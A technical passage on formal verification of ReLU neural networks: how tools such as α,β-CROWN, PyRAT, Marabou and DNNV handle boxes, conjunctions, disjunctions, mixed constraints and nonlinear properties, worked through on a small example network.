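α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear over its whole range and needs no approximation. Such a neuron is "stable".

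Over the unit square, x0 − x1 and x1 − x0 both range from −1 to 1, so the upper lines are:

```
h0 ≤ (x0 − x1 + 1)/2
h1 ≤ (x1 − x0 + 1)/2
```

Adding the two lines cancels the inputs and leaves y0 ≤ 1. The query is therefore unsat, and the verifier did not have to split the square.

In a deeper network, the algorithm works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if it is negative. It then substitutes that layer's weights and repeats the process one layer back, until the bound has the form a·x + b, where x is the network's input. Li and colleagues compare the running time to that of one backward pass in gradient computation.

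The last step is to maximize a·x + b over the input region. In a box, the maximum occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the bottom. If the resulting bound does not decide the query, α,β-CROWN cuts the box in half, either along its longest side or along the side with the largest product of width and coefficient. Both halves are boxes, so the same formula works for them, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. If the region had slanted sides, finding the maximum would generally require solving a linear program for every piece.

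Linear output conditions are convenient for a similar reason. To check y0 − 2·y1 ≥ 0.3, the verifier bounds a weighted sum of outputs, and bound propagation handles weighted sums exactly. A product such as y0 · y0 would need its own approximation.

This algorithm also handles mixed constraints easily, even though the common parser cannot represent them. The bound on y0 is already an expression in the inputs, so the verifier can bound y0 − x0 by subtracting x0 from that expression. Li and colleagues use such constraints to prove that a controlled system is stable. They check that an energy-like Lyapunov function V is lower at the next state than at the current one. The current state is the network's input, and the next state depends on its output.

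Boxes also simplify the search for counterexamples. Before computing any bounds, α,β-CROWN usually moves a large batch of inputs step by step towards a violation, returning them to the allowed region after each step. If that region is a box, this only requires clipping each coordinate to its interval.

### Conjunctions

A conjunction of output conditions is harder. Take this query over the unit square:

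y0 ≥ 0.9 and y1 ≥ 1.3.

The network can meet either condition alone, since y0 is 1 at (1, 0) and y1 is 2 at (1, 1). To see whether it can meet both at once, split on the sign of x0 − x1. If x0 ≥ x1, then y0 is x0 − x1, and adding y1 gives 2·x0. Otherwise the sum is 2·x1. In both cases

y0 + y1 = 2·max(x0, x1) ≤ 2.

The two conditions together would require a sum of at least 2.2, so the query is unsat.

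A verifier that tests the conditions one at a time misses this. It finds that y0 is at most 1 and y1 is at most 2, and neither bound rules out its condition. The two outputs reach their maxima at different inputs, but separate bounds don't record which inputs those are.

α,β-CROWN does test the conditions separately, but it repeats the test on every smaller box. Li and colleagues describe this in terms of the property, so their "or" is the query's "and". Here the property is y0 < 0.9 or y1 < 1.3, and the tool is finished with a box once it proves either part for the whole box. With linear bounds, six boxes are enough:

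| x0 | x1 | Bound that rules out the query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | y1 ≤ 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | y0 ≤ 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | y1 ≤ 1.25 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | y0 ≤ 0.75 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 1 | y1 ≤ 1.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | y0 ≤ 0.75 |

Splitting inputs works well for two inputs but not for thousands of pixels, so verifiers for large ReLU networks often split on neurons instead. Each case assumes that a particular ReLU's input is positive, or that it is not. In the example, the input of h0 is positive in the half of the square where x0 > x1. The whole network is linear there, so no neurons are left to split. But inputs near (1, 0) still satisfy y0 ≥ 0.9 and inputs near (1, 1) still satisfy y1 ≥ 1.3, so a verifier that only tests conditions separately has to answer "unknown".

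Testing the conditions jointly solves the problem. In this half of the square they are x0 − x1 ≥ 0.9 and x0 + x1 ≥ 1.3. Adding them gives 2·x0 ≥ 2.2, which contradicts x0 ≤ 1. A linear program that contains both conditions detects such contradictions.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) describes a method that needs less computation and is now part of α,β-CROWN. It uses linear constraints, including output conditions, to shrink the input region before computing new bounds. In the example, y1 ≥ 1.3 means that x0 + x1 ≥ 1.3. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.3, so the verifier can replace the unit square with the box from 0.3 to 1 in each direction. In that box, x0 − x1 lies between −0.7 and 0.7, so the two upper lines now add up to y0 ≤ 0.7, which rules out y0 ≥ 0.9 without any splitting.

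Input splitting fails on some conjunctions, such as the mixed query y0 > x0 and y0 > x1. When x0 ≥ x1, y0 − x0 equals −x1, which is never positive, so the first condition is false. When x0 ≤ x1, the second condition is false for the same reason, so a single neuron split proves the query unsat. Repeatedly halving the input ranges never finishes, because a box at the origin with side s, however small, contains both (0, s), where y0 > x0, and (s, 0), where y0 > x1. Testing the conditions separately can't rule out either one on that box. So even a verifier with exact bounds can run forever on a conjunction if it tests the conditions separately and splits only inputs.

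### Sets of outputs: zonotopes and star sets

Set propagation starts with the whole input region and computes a set that contains every possible output. The verifier then checks whether this set overlaps with the outputs described in the query. If there is no overlap, the query is unsat.

PyRAT and CORA mainly use zonotopes. A zonotope describes each variable as a fixed centre plus a weighted sum of symbols, which can each take any value from −1 to 1. Variables that share a symbol vary together. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give a rule for ReLUs that can change sign: scale the input by u/(u − l), then add a constant and a new symbol to cover the error. Applied to the example network, with symbols e0 to e3, the rule gives:

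```
x0 = 0.5 + 0.5·e0
x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1

h0 = 0.25 + 0.25·e0 − 0.25·e1 + 0.25·e2
h1 = 0.25 − 0.25·e0 + 0.25·e1 + 0.25·e3

y0 = 0.5 + 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3
y1 = 1 + 0.5·e0 + 0.5·e1
```

The largest value of y0 is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, so y0 ≥ 1.1 is again unsat. Any half-space is just as easy to check, because the maximum of a weighted sum is its centre plus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

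A half-space that involves several outputs needs one more step, which is to bound their combination. In an example from Lemesle and colleagues, the property is y0 ≤ y1, and the zonotope gives y0 = 3·e0 + 2·e1 − 2 and y1 = e0 + 2·e1. The separate ranges, −7 to 3 and −3 to 3, overlap, so they don't prove the property. But y0 − y1 is 2·e0 − 2, which is never positive, so the property holds. PyRAT computes such differences by adding a matrix multiplication to the end of the network. Constraints that mix inputs and outputs work similarly, because both are expressed in the same symbols.

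The zonotope cannot rule out the conjunction y0 ≥ 0.9 and y1 ≥ 1.3, even if the verifier tests both conditions together. The formulas for y0 and y1 share no symbol, so the zonotope is a rectangle, with y0 from 0 to 1 and y1 from 0 to 2. The true output set is only a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The point (1, 2) meets both conditions and lies in the rectangle but not in the triangle. Here the approximation causes the failure, so the verifier must split the problem or use a more precise set.

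Star sets, which nnenum and NNV use, are more precise. They also describe variables with shared symbols, but they can restrict those symbols with any linear constraints, so a star set can represent any bounded polytope exactly. When a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, an exact method splits the star set into one part for each case. In the example, this splits the square into two halves, and the output set of each half is exactly the triangle above.

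To test a conjunction, the verifier adds all the conditions to a star set's constraints and solves a linear program to check whether any point remains. Mixed constraints only add rows to this program. For a disjunction, the verifier repeats the test for each alternative and can answer unsat only if no test finds a point.

Exact computation can require a lot of computing time because, as Kochdumper and colleagues note, the output of a network with v neurons consists of 2^v convex pieces in the worst case. A common alternative, the triangle relaxation, avoids splitting by keeping only three constraints for each ReLU: the output is at least 0, at least the input, and no higher than the upper line. This relaxation is too loose for the example conjunction. At the input (1, 1), it allows h0 and h1 to be 0.5 each, so the linear program returns a false solution with y0 = 1 and y1 = 2.

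Tools therefore combine several levels of precision. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV first looks for counterexamples by simulation, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and uses exact star sets only if necessary. CORA splits both inputs and neurons. Like *Clip-and-Verify*, it uses the query to reduce the region, repeatedly narrowing the set of inputs that could be unsafe.

PyRAT can add linear constraints to its zonotopes, which makes them almost as expressive as star sets. It assigns each constraint a non-negative weight and improves the weights by gradient ascent, instead of solving a linear program exactly. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, so PyRAT can stop at any time. It also offers hybrid zonotopes, in which some symbols can only be −1 or 1. A hybrid zonotope with m such symbols represents a union of 2^m constrained zonotopes. Hybrid zonotopes can describe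 a ReLU network exactly, but checking a property then requires a mixed-integer solver, and Lemesle and colleagues report that this only works for small networks so far.

### Constraint solving

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, treats the network, the input region and the output conditions as one system of constraints and searches for a solution. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes linear constraints from piecewise-linear ones such as ReLU, which become linear once the solver fixes a case. Inputs and outputs are both variables in this system, so boxes, half-spaces, conjunctions and mixed constraints need no special treatment, and the solver handles them together from the start.

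For y0 ≥ 1.1, Marabou doesn't need to choose any cases, because the bound y0 ≤ 1 contradicts the query. By default, it computes linear bounds of the same kind as α,β-CROWN's at each new stage of the search.

For y0 ≥ 0.9 and y1 ≥ 1.3, the verifier has to split on a ReLU. When x0 ≥ x1, it can add the two conditions with weight 1 each, as above, and reach a contradiction with x0 ≤ 1. The other case is symmetric. In its proof-producing mode, Marabou records weights like these so that a separate checker can confirm an unsat verdict.

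Solvers can handle a disjunction the same way as a ReLU. Wu and colleagues show this for y = max(a, b). Marabou introduces two variables, s = y − a and t = y − b, and requires both to be at least zero. The maximum must equal a or b, so either s ≤ 0 or t ≤ 0. To try either case, Marabou only has to change a bound on one variable, which is much faster than adding a new equation.

An "or" between output conditions is also a choice between linear cases. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) report in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* that users can encode complex combinations of "and" and "or" directly in constraint-based tools such as Marabou, but that this ties them to one solver.

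NeuralSAT combines this kind of search with bound propagation. Its overall design is based on general logic solvers such as Z3. One part of the program assigns each ReLU a case, and another checks whether the assignments so far are consistent with the query. If they are not, NeuralSAT learns a rule that prevents it from trying the conflicting combination again. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the consistency check as bound propagation. NeuralSAT also uses the Gurobi optimiser to solve linear programs. Its ability to search over ReLU cases does not by itself mean that its input format accepts arbitrary combinations of "and" and "or".

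### Disjunctions and normal forms

A query is in disjunctive normal form if it is a disjunction of conjunctions, which a verifier can check one at a time. To convert a query into this form, multiply out the "and"s over the "or"s, as in algebra. For example, the query

(x0 ≤ 0.2 or x0 ≥ 0.8) and (y0 ≥ 0.9 or y1 ≥ 1.9)

over the unit square becomes four cases:

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| x0 ≤ 0.2 and y0 ≥ 0.9 | sat, at (0, 1) |
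| x0 ≤ 0.2 and y1 ≥ 1.9 | unsat, because y1 is at most 1.2 |
| x0 ≥ 0.8 and y0 ≥ 0.9 | sat, at (1, 0) |
| x0 ≥ 0.8 and y1 ≥ 1.9 | sat, at (1, 1) |

The common parser's format groups these cases into two boxes with two alternative output conditions each. The verifier can then propagate each box once and check both of its conditions against the result.

A query with m two-way choices has 2m atoms, but multiplying it out gives 2^m cases with m atoms each. For m = 20, 40 atoms become 1,048,576 cases with almost 21 million atoms in total. A converter can drop contradictory cases, such as one with both x0 ≤ 0.2 and x0 ≥ 0.8, but in the worst case all of them remain.

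Not every long property causes this growth. Suppose a property requires m rules of the form "if A, then B" to hold. A counterexample only has to violate one rule, so the query is a disjunction of m cases, each of the form "A and not B". The growth occurs when a property lists acceptable alternatives, such as "A1 and B1, or A2 and B2". A counterexample must then violate every alternative, and it can violate each one in two ways. The permitted manoeuvres in the cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues form such a list.

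α,β-CROWN uses the equivalent form for properties. Li and colleagues convert the property into a conjunction of disjunctions, which is exactly the negation of a query in disjunctive normal form. The tool checks all parts of a disjunction together as entries of one vector. It puts the members of the outer conjunction on its list of open problems, and the property holds once it has proved them all.

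Constraint solvers can avoid listing all the cases in advance. They choose one side of the first "or" and check whether it already leads to a contradiction before moving on to the next "or". If the first choice is impossible on its own, the solver skips half of all the combinations. In the worst case it still has to try exponentially many combinations, as it may have to for the ReLUs.

Afzal and colleagues observe that VNN-LIB allows any combination of linear conditions, but that most verifiers work best with a plain conjunction ("and") or disjunction ("or") of conditions on the outputs. Adapting a verifier to more complicated conditions requires detailed knowledge of its code, which isn't public for some commercial tools. Such conditions can also prevent a verifier from using gradient-based searches for counterexamples. *Verifying a specification*, part of the documentation for the Vehicle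 specification language, explains that many verifiers do not support disjunction, so a single property often becomes many queries.

The Python package for VNN-LIB 2.0 can automatically linearise arithmetic expressions, convert a query to disjunctive normal form and produce the older competition format. The user does not have to rewrite the query by hand, but the conversion can still increase the number of cases.

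### Regions that are not boxes

Users often want to check a region that is not a box. Suppose the inputs of the example network must also satisfy x0 + x1 ≤ 1, which leaves a triangle. The query y1 ≥ 1.3 is then unsat, because y1 equals x0 + x1. But the smallest box around the triangle is the whole unit square, where y1 can reach 2. Replacing a region with a surrounding box never produces a false proof, but it can make a true property impossible to prove.

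Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN supports only box regions, so they add the condition that defines the region to the query. Here the verifier searches the whole square for an input with x0 + x1 ≤ 1 and y1 ≥ 1.3. It can discard any box on which one of these conditions is impossible. This includes every box whose width and height add up to less than 0.3, because x0 + x1 cannot be at most 1 at one point of such a box and at least 1.3 at another. For an irregular region, adding the condition is generally much better than trying to prove the property on the whole surrounding box. The tutorial warns that such a proof is likely to fail even when the property holds on the region.

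Bound propagation does not require the input region to be a box. ModelVerification.jl's *Input-Output Specification*, the documentation for a separate Julia toolbox, lists polytopes, zonotopes and star sets among the input regions for its version of CROWN. The α,β-CROWN tutorial also mentions polytopes as possible input regions for its underlying bounding library. The restriction to boxes therefore comes from the complete tool and how it splits regions, and other programs can use the same bounds on regions that are not boxes.

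The maximum of a linear expression has a simple formula over some curved regions, as it does over boxes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) propagates bounds from one such type of region, ellipsoids. For example, the maximum of x0 + x1 is 1 + 0.5·√2, or about 1.71, over the disc of radius 0.5 around the centre of the unit square, compared with 2 over the square. Ellipsoids are less convenient to split than boxes because the pieces are not ellipsoids.

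*Fit-LRP* (2026) computes linear bounds for tilted polytopes and non-convex regions. It also reports that making the hidden-layer bounds more precise soon brings little benefit, so a quick approximation of the input constraints is usually better than an exact calculation. Boxes may therefore remain useful inside verifiers even when users can specify other regions.

Verifiers can also split the input space along arbitrary hyperplanes instead of halving one input's range at a time, as *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) shows. In the example network, one cut along x0 = x1 makes every neuron stable. No finite number of ordinary box splits can do this, because the diagonal always runs through some of the boxes.

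For images, a standard robustness box lets every pixel vary independently, so it doesn't capture the coordinated changes that a filter such as a blur makes across many pixels. In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and colleagues identify such changes as a gap in existing verification methods. The developers of NeuralSAT also cite *CLAD* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), a paper on a constrained abstract domain, which is a way of representing sets with constraints attached. PyRAT's constrained zonotopes are another example.

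### Algorithm limits and parser limits

A tool may reject a query because its algorithm can't use the constraint or because its parser can't read it. A new parser can fix only the second problem. Tools that rely on the common parser can't read the query y0 > x0, even though bound propagation, zonotopes and star sets can all handle constraints that mix inputs and outputs. Strict inequalities can also be a parser problem. Ladner and colleagues report that the parser in Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, didn't support them. Some competition tools also used the VNN-LIB 1.0 version of a benchmark when the 2.0 version contained a construct they didn't recognize.

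By contrast, a verifier that tests conditions separately and splits only on neurons is limited by its algorithm. A better parser would pass it y0 ≥ 0.9 and y1 ≥ 1.3 correctly, but the verifier would still return "unknown". The algorithm is also what prevents a tool whose final check is a linear program from handling a query such as y0 · y0 > y1.

The table combines the tools' published descriptions with their entries in the 2026 competition. "Competition form" means the form of query allowed there, which could contain "or" over groups of conditions on both inputs and outputs. "Not stated" means that the tool's description in the competition report does not mention mixed constraints. Marabou did not enter in 2026, and its row describes version 2.0 as of 2024.

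| Tool | What the algorithm works with | Property constraints accepted | Mixed constraints | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds over boxes | Linear and supported nonlinear conditions, with any "and" and "or" after conversion | Yes | Li and colleagues |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes and other sets, starting from boxes | A range for each input; "and", "or" and "not" over outputs; VNN-LIB 2.0 since 2026 | Limited in 2025, extended in 2026 | Lemesle and colleagues; Ladner and colleagues |
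| CORA | Zonotopes | Competition form | Not stated | Ladner and colleagues |
| nnenum | Star sets | Competition form | Not stated, but included in the query form that Teuber and colleagues attribute to it | Ladner and colleagues |
| NNV | Star sets | Competition form, read as input bounds and output half-spaces | Not in the form its tutorial describes | Ladner and colleagues; NNV's tutorial |
| NeuralSAT | Neuron cases checked by bound propagation | Competition form | Not stated | Ladner and colleagues |
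| Marabou | Linear and piecewise-linear constraints | Any linear constraints; nested "and" and "or" by direct encoding | Yes, through its Python interface | Wu and colleagues; Afzal and colleagues |

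## Changing the network so that the property fits, 2017 to 2025

When a property did not fit into boxes and half-spaces, VNN-LIB 1.0 users could change the network instead. They added layers that computed part of the property, saved the result as a new ONNX file, and wrote a simple query on the new outputs. The verifier needed no new parser because it still received an ordinary network and query.

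### Logical conditions as layers

For simplicity, *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) defines a query as a list of linear conditions joined by "and". In a short remark, Ehlers suggests handling any other combination of "and" and "or" by adding an output neuron to the network that is at least 0 exactly when the combination is true. The query then needs only one condition on the outputs, that this neuron is at least 0.

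Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe which layers to add. A condition such as y0 ≥ 0.9 becomes a linear layer that computes p = y0 − 0.9, which is at least 0 when the condition holds. For two such values p and q, "or" and "and" become a maximum and a minimum:

```
p ≥ 0 or q ≥ 0     is the same as   max(p, q) ≥ 0
p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0    is the same as   min(p, q) ≥ 0
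```

Many image networks already contain max-pooling layers, which compute maxima, and min(p, q) equals −max(−p, −q). For tools that don't support max-pooling, ReLUs are enough, because max(p, q) = p + max(0, q − p). Repeating these steps reduces any combination of linear output conditions to a single number. Bunel and colleagues apply this to the property itself, so the property holds if the new output's minimum is positive. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses the same canonical form.

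The query y0 ≥ 0.9 and y1 ≥ 1.3 over the unit square becomes the question whether

m = min(y0 − 0.9, y1 − 1.3)

can reach 0. The largest value of m is −0.1, at the input (1, 0.2), so the query is unsat. The value also gives a margin: both thresholds could be almost 0.1 lower and the query would still be unsat.

This rewriting can help a verifier that tests conditions separately and splits only on neurons, which could not decide the original query. To see what changes, take the half of the square where x0 > x1. There p = x0 − x1 − 0.9 and q = x0 + x1 − 1.3, and the new layer computes min(p, q) as q − max(0, q − p). Applying the lower line for a ReLU, α·z ≤ max(0, z), gives

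min(p, q) ≤ α·p + (1 − α)·q.

With α = 0.5, the right-hand side is x0 − 1.1, which is at most −0.1. The other half is symmetric, so the verifier can prove the query unsat. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound would use only one of the conditions and the proof would fail, so the verifier has to adjust α, as α,β-CROWN does.

For Bunel and colleagues, the advantage of the canonical form is that one procedure can prove a property with several "or" clauses. Katz and colleagues had split such properties into separate queries. Bunel and colleagues do not claim that the form makes problems easier in general.

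The competition benchmark SAT ReLU shows how much of a query's difficulty can move from the property into the network. According to Ladner and colleagues, Edoardo Manino created it by generating random logical formulas with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables and turning each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. One output reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and the other stays at 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The query has just two simple output conditions, but answering it means deciding whether any assignment of the variables makes the formula true. In 2026 NNV found all 50 counterexamples in this benchmark but proved none of the 50 unsat queries, while four other tools solved all 100.

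Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) later proved the general result in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. Any query that combines linear conditions with "and", "or" and "not" reduces to asking whether a network with a single output can reach 0. They note that researchers had already relied on this equivalence, and believe that they are the first to prove it formally.

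By 2025, users no longer had to add layers to the network for every "or" in a property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition already accepted the same form of query as in 2026. Mixed constraints, comparisons between two inputs and nonlinear conditions still required changes to the network.

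### Automatic rewriting in DNNV and DNNF

DNNV, the translator by Shriver and colleagues, automates the rewriting. It negates the property, converts the result to disjunctive normal form and creates a separate problem for each conjunction. For every output condition in the conjunction, it adds a ReLU that measures by how much the condition fails. A final layer adds up these amounts. For y0 ≥ 0.9 and y1 ≥ 1.3, the new output is

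r = max(0, 0.9 − y0) + max(0, 1.3 − y1).

An input is a counterexample exactly when r is 0. At (1, 0), the first condition holds and the second fails by 0.3, so r is 0.3. The smallest value of r in the square is 0.2, so no counterexample exists.

DNNV also adds a second output that is always 0, so that the new network looks like a two-class classifier. The property then requires the first class to have the higher score everywhere in the region. This lets DNNV use tools such as MIPVerify, which only check local robustness. In one example from Shriver and colleagues, if a clothing classifier recognises a coat, its score for "pullover" must not be lower than its score for "sneaker". MIPVerify cannot check this property directly, and to check it with Neurify, another verifier, users would have to write new code and recompile the tool.

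Some properties need more than one new network. DNNV's documentation page *Property Reduction* gives the example of a drone controller that predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision from a camera image. If the probability is at most 0.1, the angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. The drone can violate this by steering too far left or too far right, so the negation has two cases and DNNV builds a network for each.

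With DNNV, the verifier Planet could run 16 of 19 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum could run 13 instead of 1. These gains come from file translation and network simplification as well as the rewriting.

The method has a weakness with strict comparisons. DNNV replaces y < b with y ≤ b′, where b′ is the largest number below b that the computer can represent. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that there is no largest real number below b. A verifier that reasons about real numbers could therefore miss a counterexample where y lies between b′ and b, although that gap is extremely small.

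The same team's tool, DNNF, uses property reduction to search for counterexamples. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer) aims to apply existing attacks on classifiers to a wider range of properties. Such attacks often follow a gradient, and r provides one because it shrinks as an input gets closer to being a counterexample. DNNF cannot prove that a property holds, but Bak and colleagues report that it supports direct comparisons between inputs and outputs, such as y > x, whereas DNNV's published algorithm assumes separate conditions on inputs and outputs.

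### Mixed constraints and skip connections

Suppose a user wants to prove this property of the example network on the unit square:

if x0 ≥ x1, then y0 ≤ x0.

The query is x0 ≥ x1 and y0 > x0. The common parser cannot represent either condition, but the user can get around this by adding two outputs to the network:

```
y2 = x0 − x1
y3 = y0 − x0
```

To compute them, the last layer needs the original inputs x0 and x1, which a skip connection carries past the hidden layer. If a tool does not support skip connections, the user can add hidden neurons that compute max(0, x0) and max(0, x1), which equal x0 and x1 on the unit square. An input that can be negative needs two neurons, because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

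Both conditions are now about outputs only, and the end of the VNN-LIB file is:

```
(assert (>= Y_2 0.0))
(assert (>= Y_3 0.1))
```

The verdict is unsat. Where x0 ≥ x1, y0 equals x0 − x1, so y3 equals −x1 and is never positive. The query replaces the strict comparison with a margin of 0.1, so the verdict proves only that y0 is less than x0 + 0.1.

The margin also helps verifiers that split the input region. Repeatedly halving the region never settled the query y0 > x0 and y0 > x1, but with the margin, once the boxes are small enough, no box contains both a point with y2 ≥ 0 and a point with y3 ≥ 0.1.

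The LinearizeNN benchmark uses this construction for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its authors, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, had approximated the controller by a set of linear models, each for a different part of the input space. They wanted to verify that the controller's output stays within a fixed tolerance of each model:

A·x + b + lower tolerance ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + upper tolerance.

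Both sides depend on the input x, so they added a skip connection and a linear layer that combines the inputs and outputs. They attribute the change to a limitation of VNN-LIB. The example network has simple linear models of this kind. For instance, x0 − x1 predicts y0 exactly in the quarter of the square where x0 ≥ 0.5 and x1 ≤ 0.5, so an added output y0 − x0 + x1 would be 0 throughout that quarter.

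Users can sometimes avoid mixed constraints by checking many small regions. The cGAN benchmark contains networks that generate an image of a car at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the image. Each query restricts the requested distance to a small range and checks whether the estimate stays within a slightly larger one. This needs no skip connection, but it is less precise, since a request between 9.9 and 10.1 and an estimate between 9.8 and 10.2 could still differ by 0.3.

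### Two copies side by side

Some properties compare the network's outputs on two different inputs. Monotonicity, for example, requires that the output not fall when one input rises and the others stay the same. VNN-LIB 1.0 has only one set each of input and output variables, so the user has to put two copies of the network into one file.

To check whether y0 and y1 can fall as x0 rises, call the increase d. The combined network has three inputs, x0, x1 and d. The first copy receives (x0, x1) and the second receives (x0 + d, x1). An extra layer subtracts the first copy's outputs from the second's:

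```
First copy                     Second copy
h0 = max(0, x0 − x1)           k0 = max(0, x0 + d − x1)
h1 = max(0, x1 − x0)           k1 = max(0, x1 − x0 − d)
h2 = max(0, x0 + x1)           k2 = max(0, x0 + d + x1)

change in y0 = (k0 + k1) − (h0 + h1)
change in y1 = k2 − h2
```

The output y1 never falls. The inputs to both of its ReLUs are never negative, so y1 changes by exactly d, and the query "change in y1 ≤ −0.1" is unsat. The same query for y0 is sat. For example, at x0 = 0, x1 = 1 and d = 1, the first copy receives (0, 1) and gives y0 = 1, while the second receives (1, 1) and gives y0 = 0.

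The subtraction has to happen inside the network, where x0 and x1 cancel and only d remains. If the verifier bounded the copies separately, it would find that y1 lies between 0 and 2 in the first copy and between 0 and 3 in the second. These ranges would allow y1 to fall by 2.

Using d as an input also changes the input region. If the second value of x0 were an input instead, the region would need the slanted condition that this value is at least x0. With d, the condition becomes d ≥ 0, which fits into a box. But x0 + d must not exceed 1, which is also a slanted condition. If the user lets both x0 and d range from 0 to 1, the second copy can receive values of up to 2.

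An unsat verdict on this larger box still proves the property, but a sat verdict may come from an input outside the intended region. For example, suppose the user checks whether y0 can exceed 1.1 in the second copy. It cannot inside the unit square, but at x0 = 1, x1 = 0 and d = 1 the second copy receives (2, 0) and outputs 2. The user can exclude such cases by adding x0 + d as another output and requiring it to be at most 1.

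Layers placed before the original network, like the one that computes x0 + d, can also replace the input region altogether. The competition's distribution-shift benchmark, from the Marabou team, places an image generator in front of a digit classifier. The generator slants a given digit by an amount that depends on a few hidden variables. A simple region for those variables describes a set of slanted digits that would be hard to describe pixel by pixel. The proof covers only images the generator can produce.

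NN4Sys, a benchmark of neural networks for computer systems, includes monotonicity checks, which test whether a larger input produces a larger output. The checks cover networks that estimate how many entries a database search will return and networks that choose the quality of a video stream.

The networks in the cersyve benchmark are safety certificates, which mark a set of a control system's states as safe. Every state in this set must satisfy the safety constraints, and the system must never leave the set once it is inside, a condition called forward invariance. Checking forward invariance for a single step requires both the current state and the next one, which depends on the controller and the system's physics. The benchmark therefore combines the certificate, the controller, the safety constraints and the system dynamics in one ONNX file, so the query needs only bounds on the state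 and two output inequalities.

The added layers let a single open-loop query about one step establish safety over time, because if no single step leads out of the safe set, no sequence of steps does either. The result depends on how accurately those layers describe the physics.

### Nonlinear functions inside the network

The query y0 · y0 > y1 on the example network is not linear. But if the user adds the output

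w = y0 · y0 − y1,

the query w ≥ 0.1 is linear and normalized. The largest value of w is 0, so the verdict is unsat. The multiplication has moved from the query into the network, where the verifier still has to handle it. The main alternative is to keep the network unchanged and split the nonlinear property into linear queries.

The ml4acopf benchmark does this on a larger scale. Its networks predict how to run an electrical grid for a given power demand. The predictions should satisfy physical and operational constraints, such as limits on the power through each line, and the benchmark checks that violations stay below a tolerance. Calculating the violations requires sines, cosines and squares. VNN-LIB 1.0 does not support trigonometric functions, so each network has an added second part that does this calculation, and the query compares the result with a constant.

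α,β-CROWN handles such operators with GenBaB, a method from 2024 that extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. The basic idea is the same as for ReLUs: the verifier encloses each curve between two straight lines. For a number z between l and u, the square satisfies

2t·z − t² ≤ z² ≤ (l + u)·z − l·u.

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line touches it at z = t. Between 0 and 1, with t = 0.5, the lower bound is z − 0.25 and the upper bound is z. Sines and sigmoids can bend both ways within one range, so finding good lines for them takes more care. A product of two variables needs planes instead of lines.

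In the example, y0 lies between 0 and 1, so y0 · y0 ≤ y0 and w ≤ y0 − y1. Over the whole square, the linear bounds give w ≤ 1 − x0 − x1. This bound reaches 1 at the origin, so it does not decide the query. After a split on the sign of x0 − x1, y0 − y1 equals −2·x1 in one half and −2·x0 in the other. Neither is positive, so w cannot reach 0.1.

Sometimes the approximation of the curve is too loose. A ReLU becomes linear after a single split at zero, but a curve has no such point, so the verifier has to divide the operator's input range and fit new lines to each piece. For z² between 0 and 1, the two lines are 0.25 apart, and a split at 0.5 reduces the gap to 0.0625 in each half. More splits shrink the gap further but never remove it.

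For some functions, researchers do not know whether any algorithm can always reach a verdict. Isac and colleagues prove that, for networks with sigmoid and similar functions, this question is equivalent to Tarski's problem about the exponential function, which has been open since the 1950s. Moving a sigmoid into the network may therefore remove the guarantee of a verdict that a complete verifier offers for ReLU networks. Squares and products alone do not raise this difficulty, because general algorithms exist for real arithmetic with addition and multiplication.

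Users can also replace a difficult function with an approximation. LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, concerns the stability of a drone controller. It replaces the drone's equations of motion, which would require trigonometric functions, with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. This makes the query easier for verifiers to support, but a proof applies to the approximation and not directly to the drone.

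### The costs of rewriting

A proof about a rewritten network applies to the new file, but the user deploys the old one. Roy and colleagues criticise merged ONNX models for this reason. The problem is mild if the original layers are still present and unchanged, as in the skip-connection example, because the user can compare them with the deployed network. It is more serious for the database indexes in NN4Sys. Such indexes use several small networks, and the first network's output determines which one runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle this switch, so NN4Sys uses a single larger network trained for the same task. A proof about that network does not guarantee anything about the original system.

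Rewriting also makes files harder to reuse. If part of an ACAS Xu property is encoded in the network, a single property file is no longer enough. The user needs 45 modified networks for that property and another 45 for the next property of this kind.

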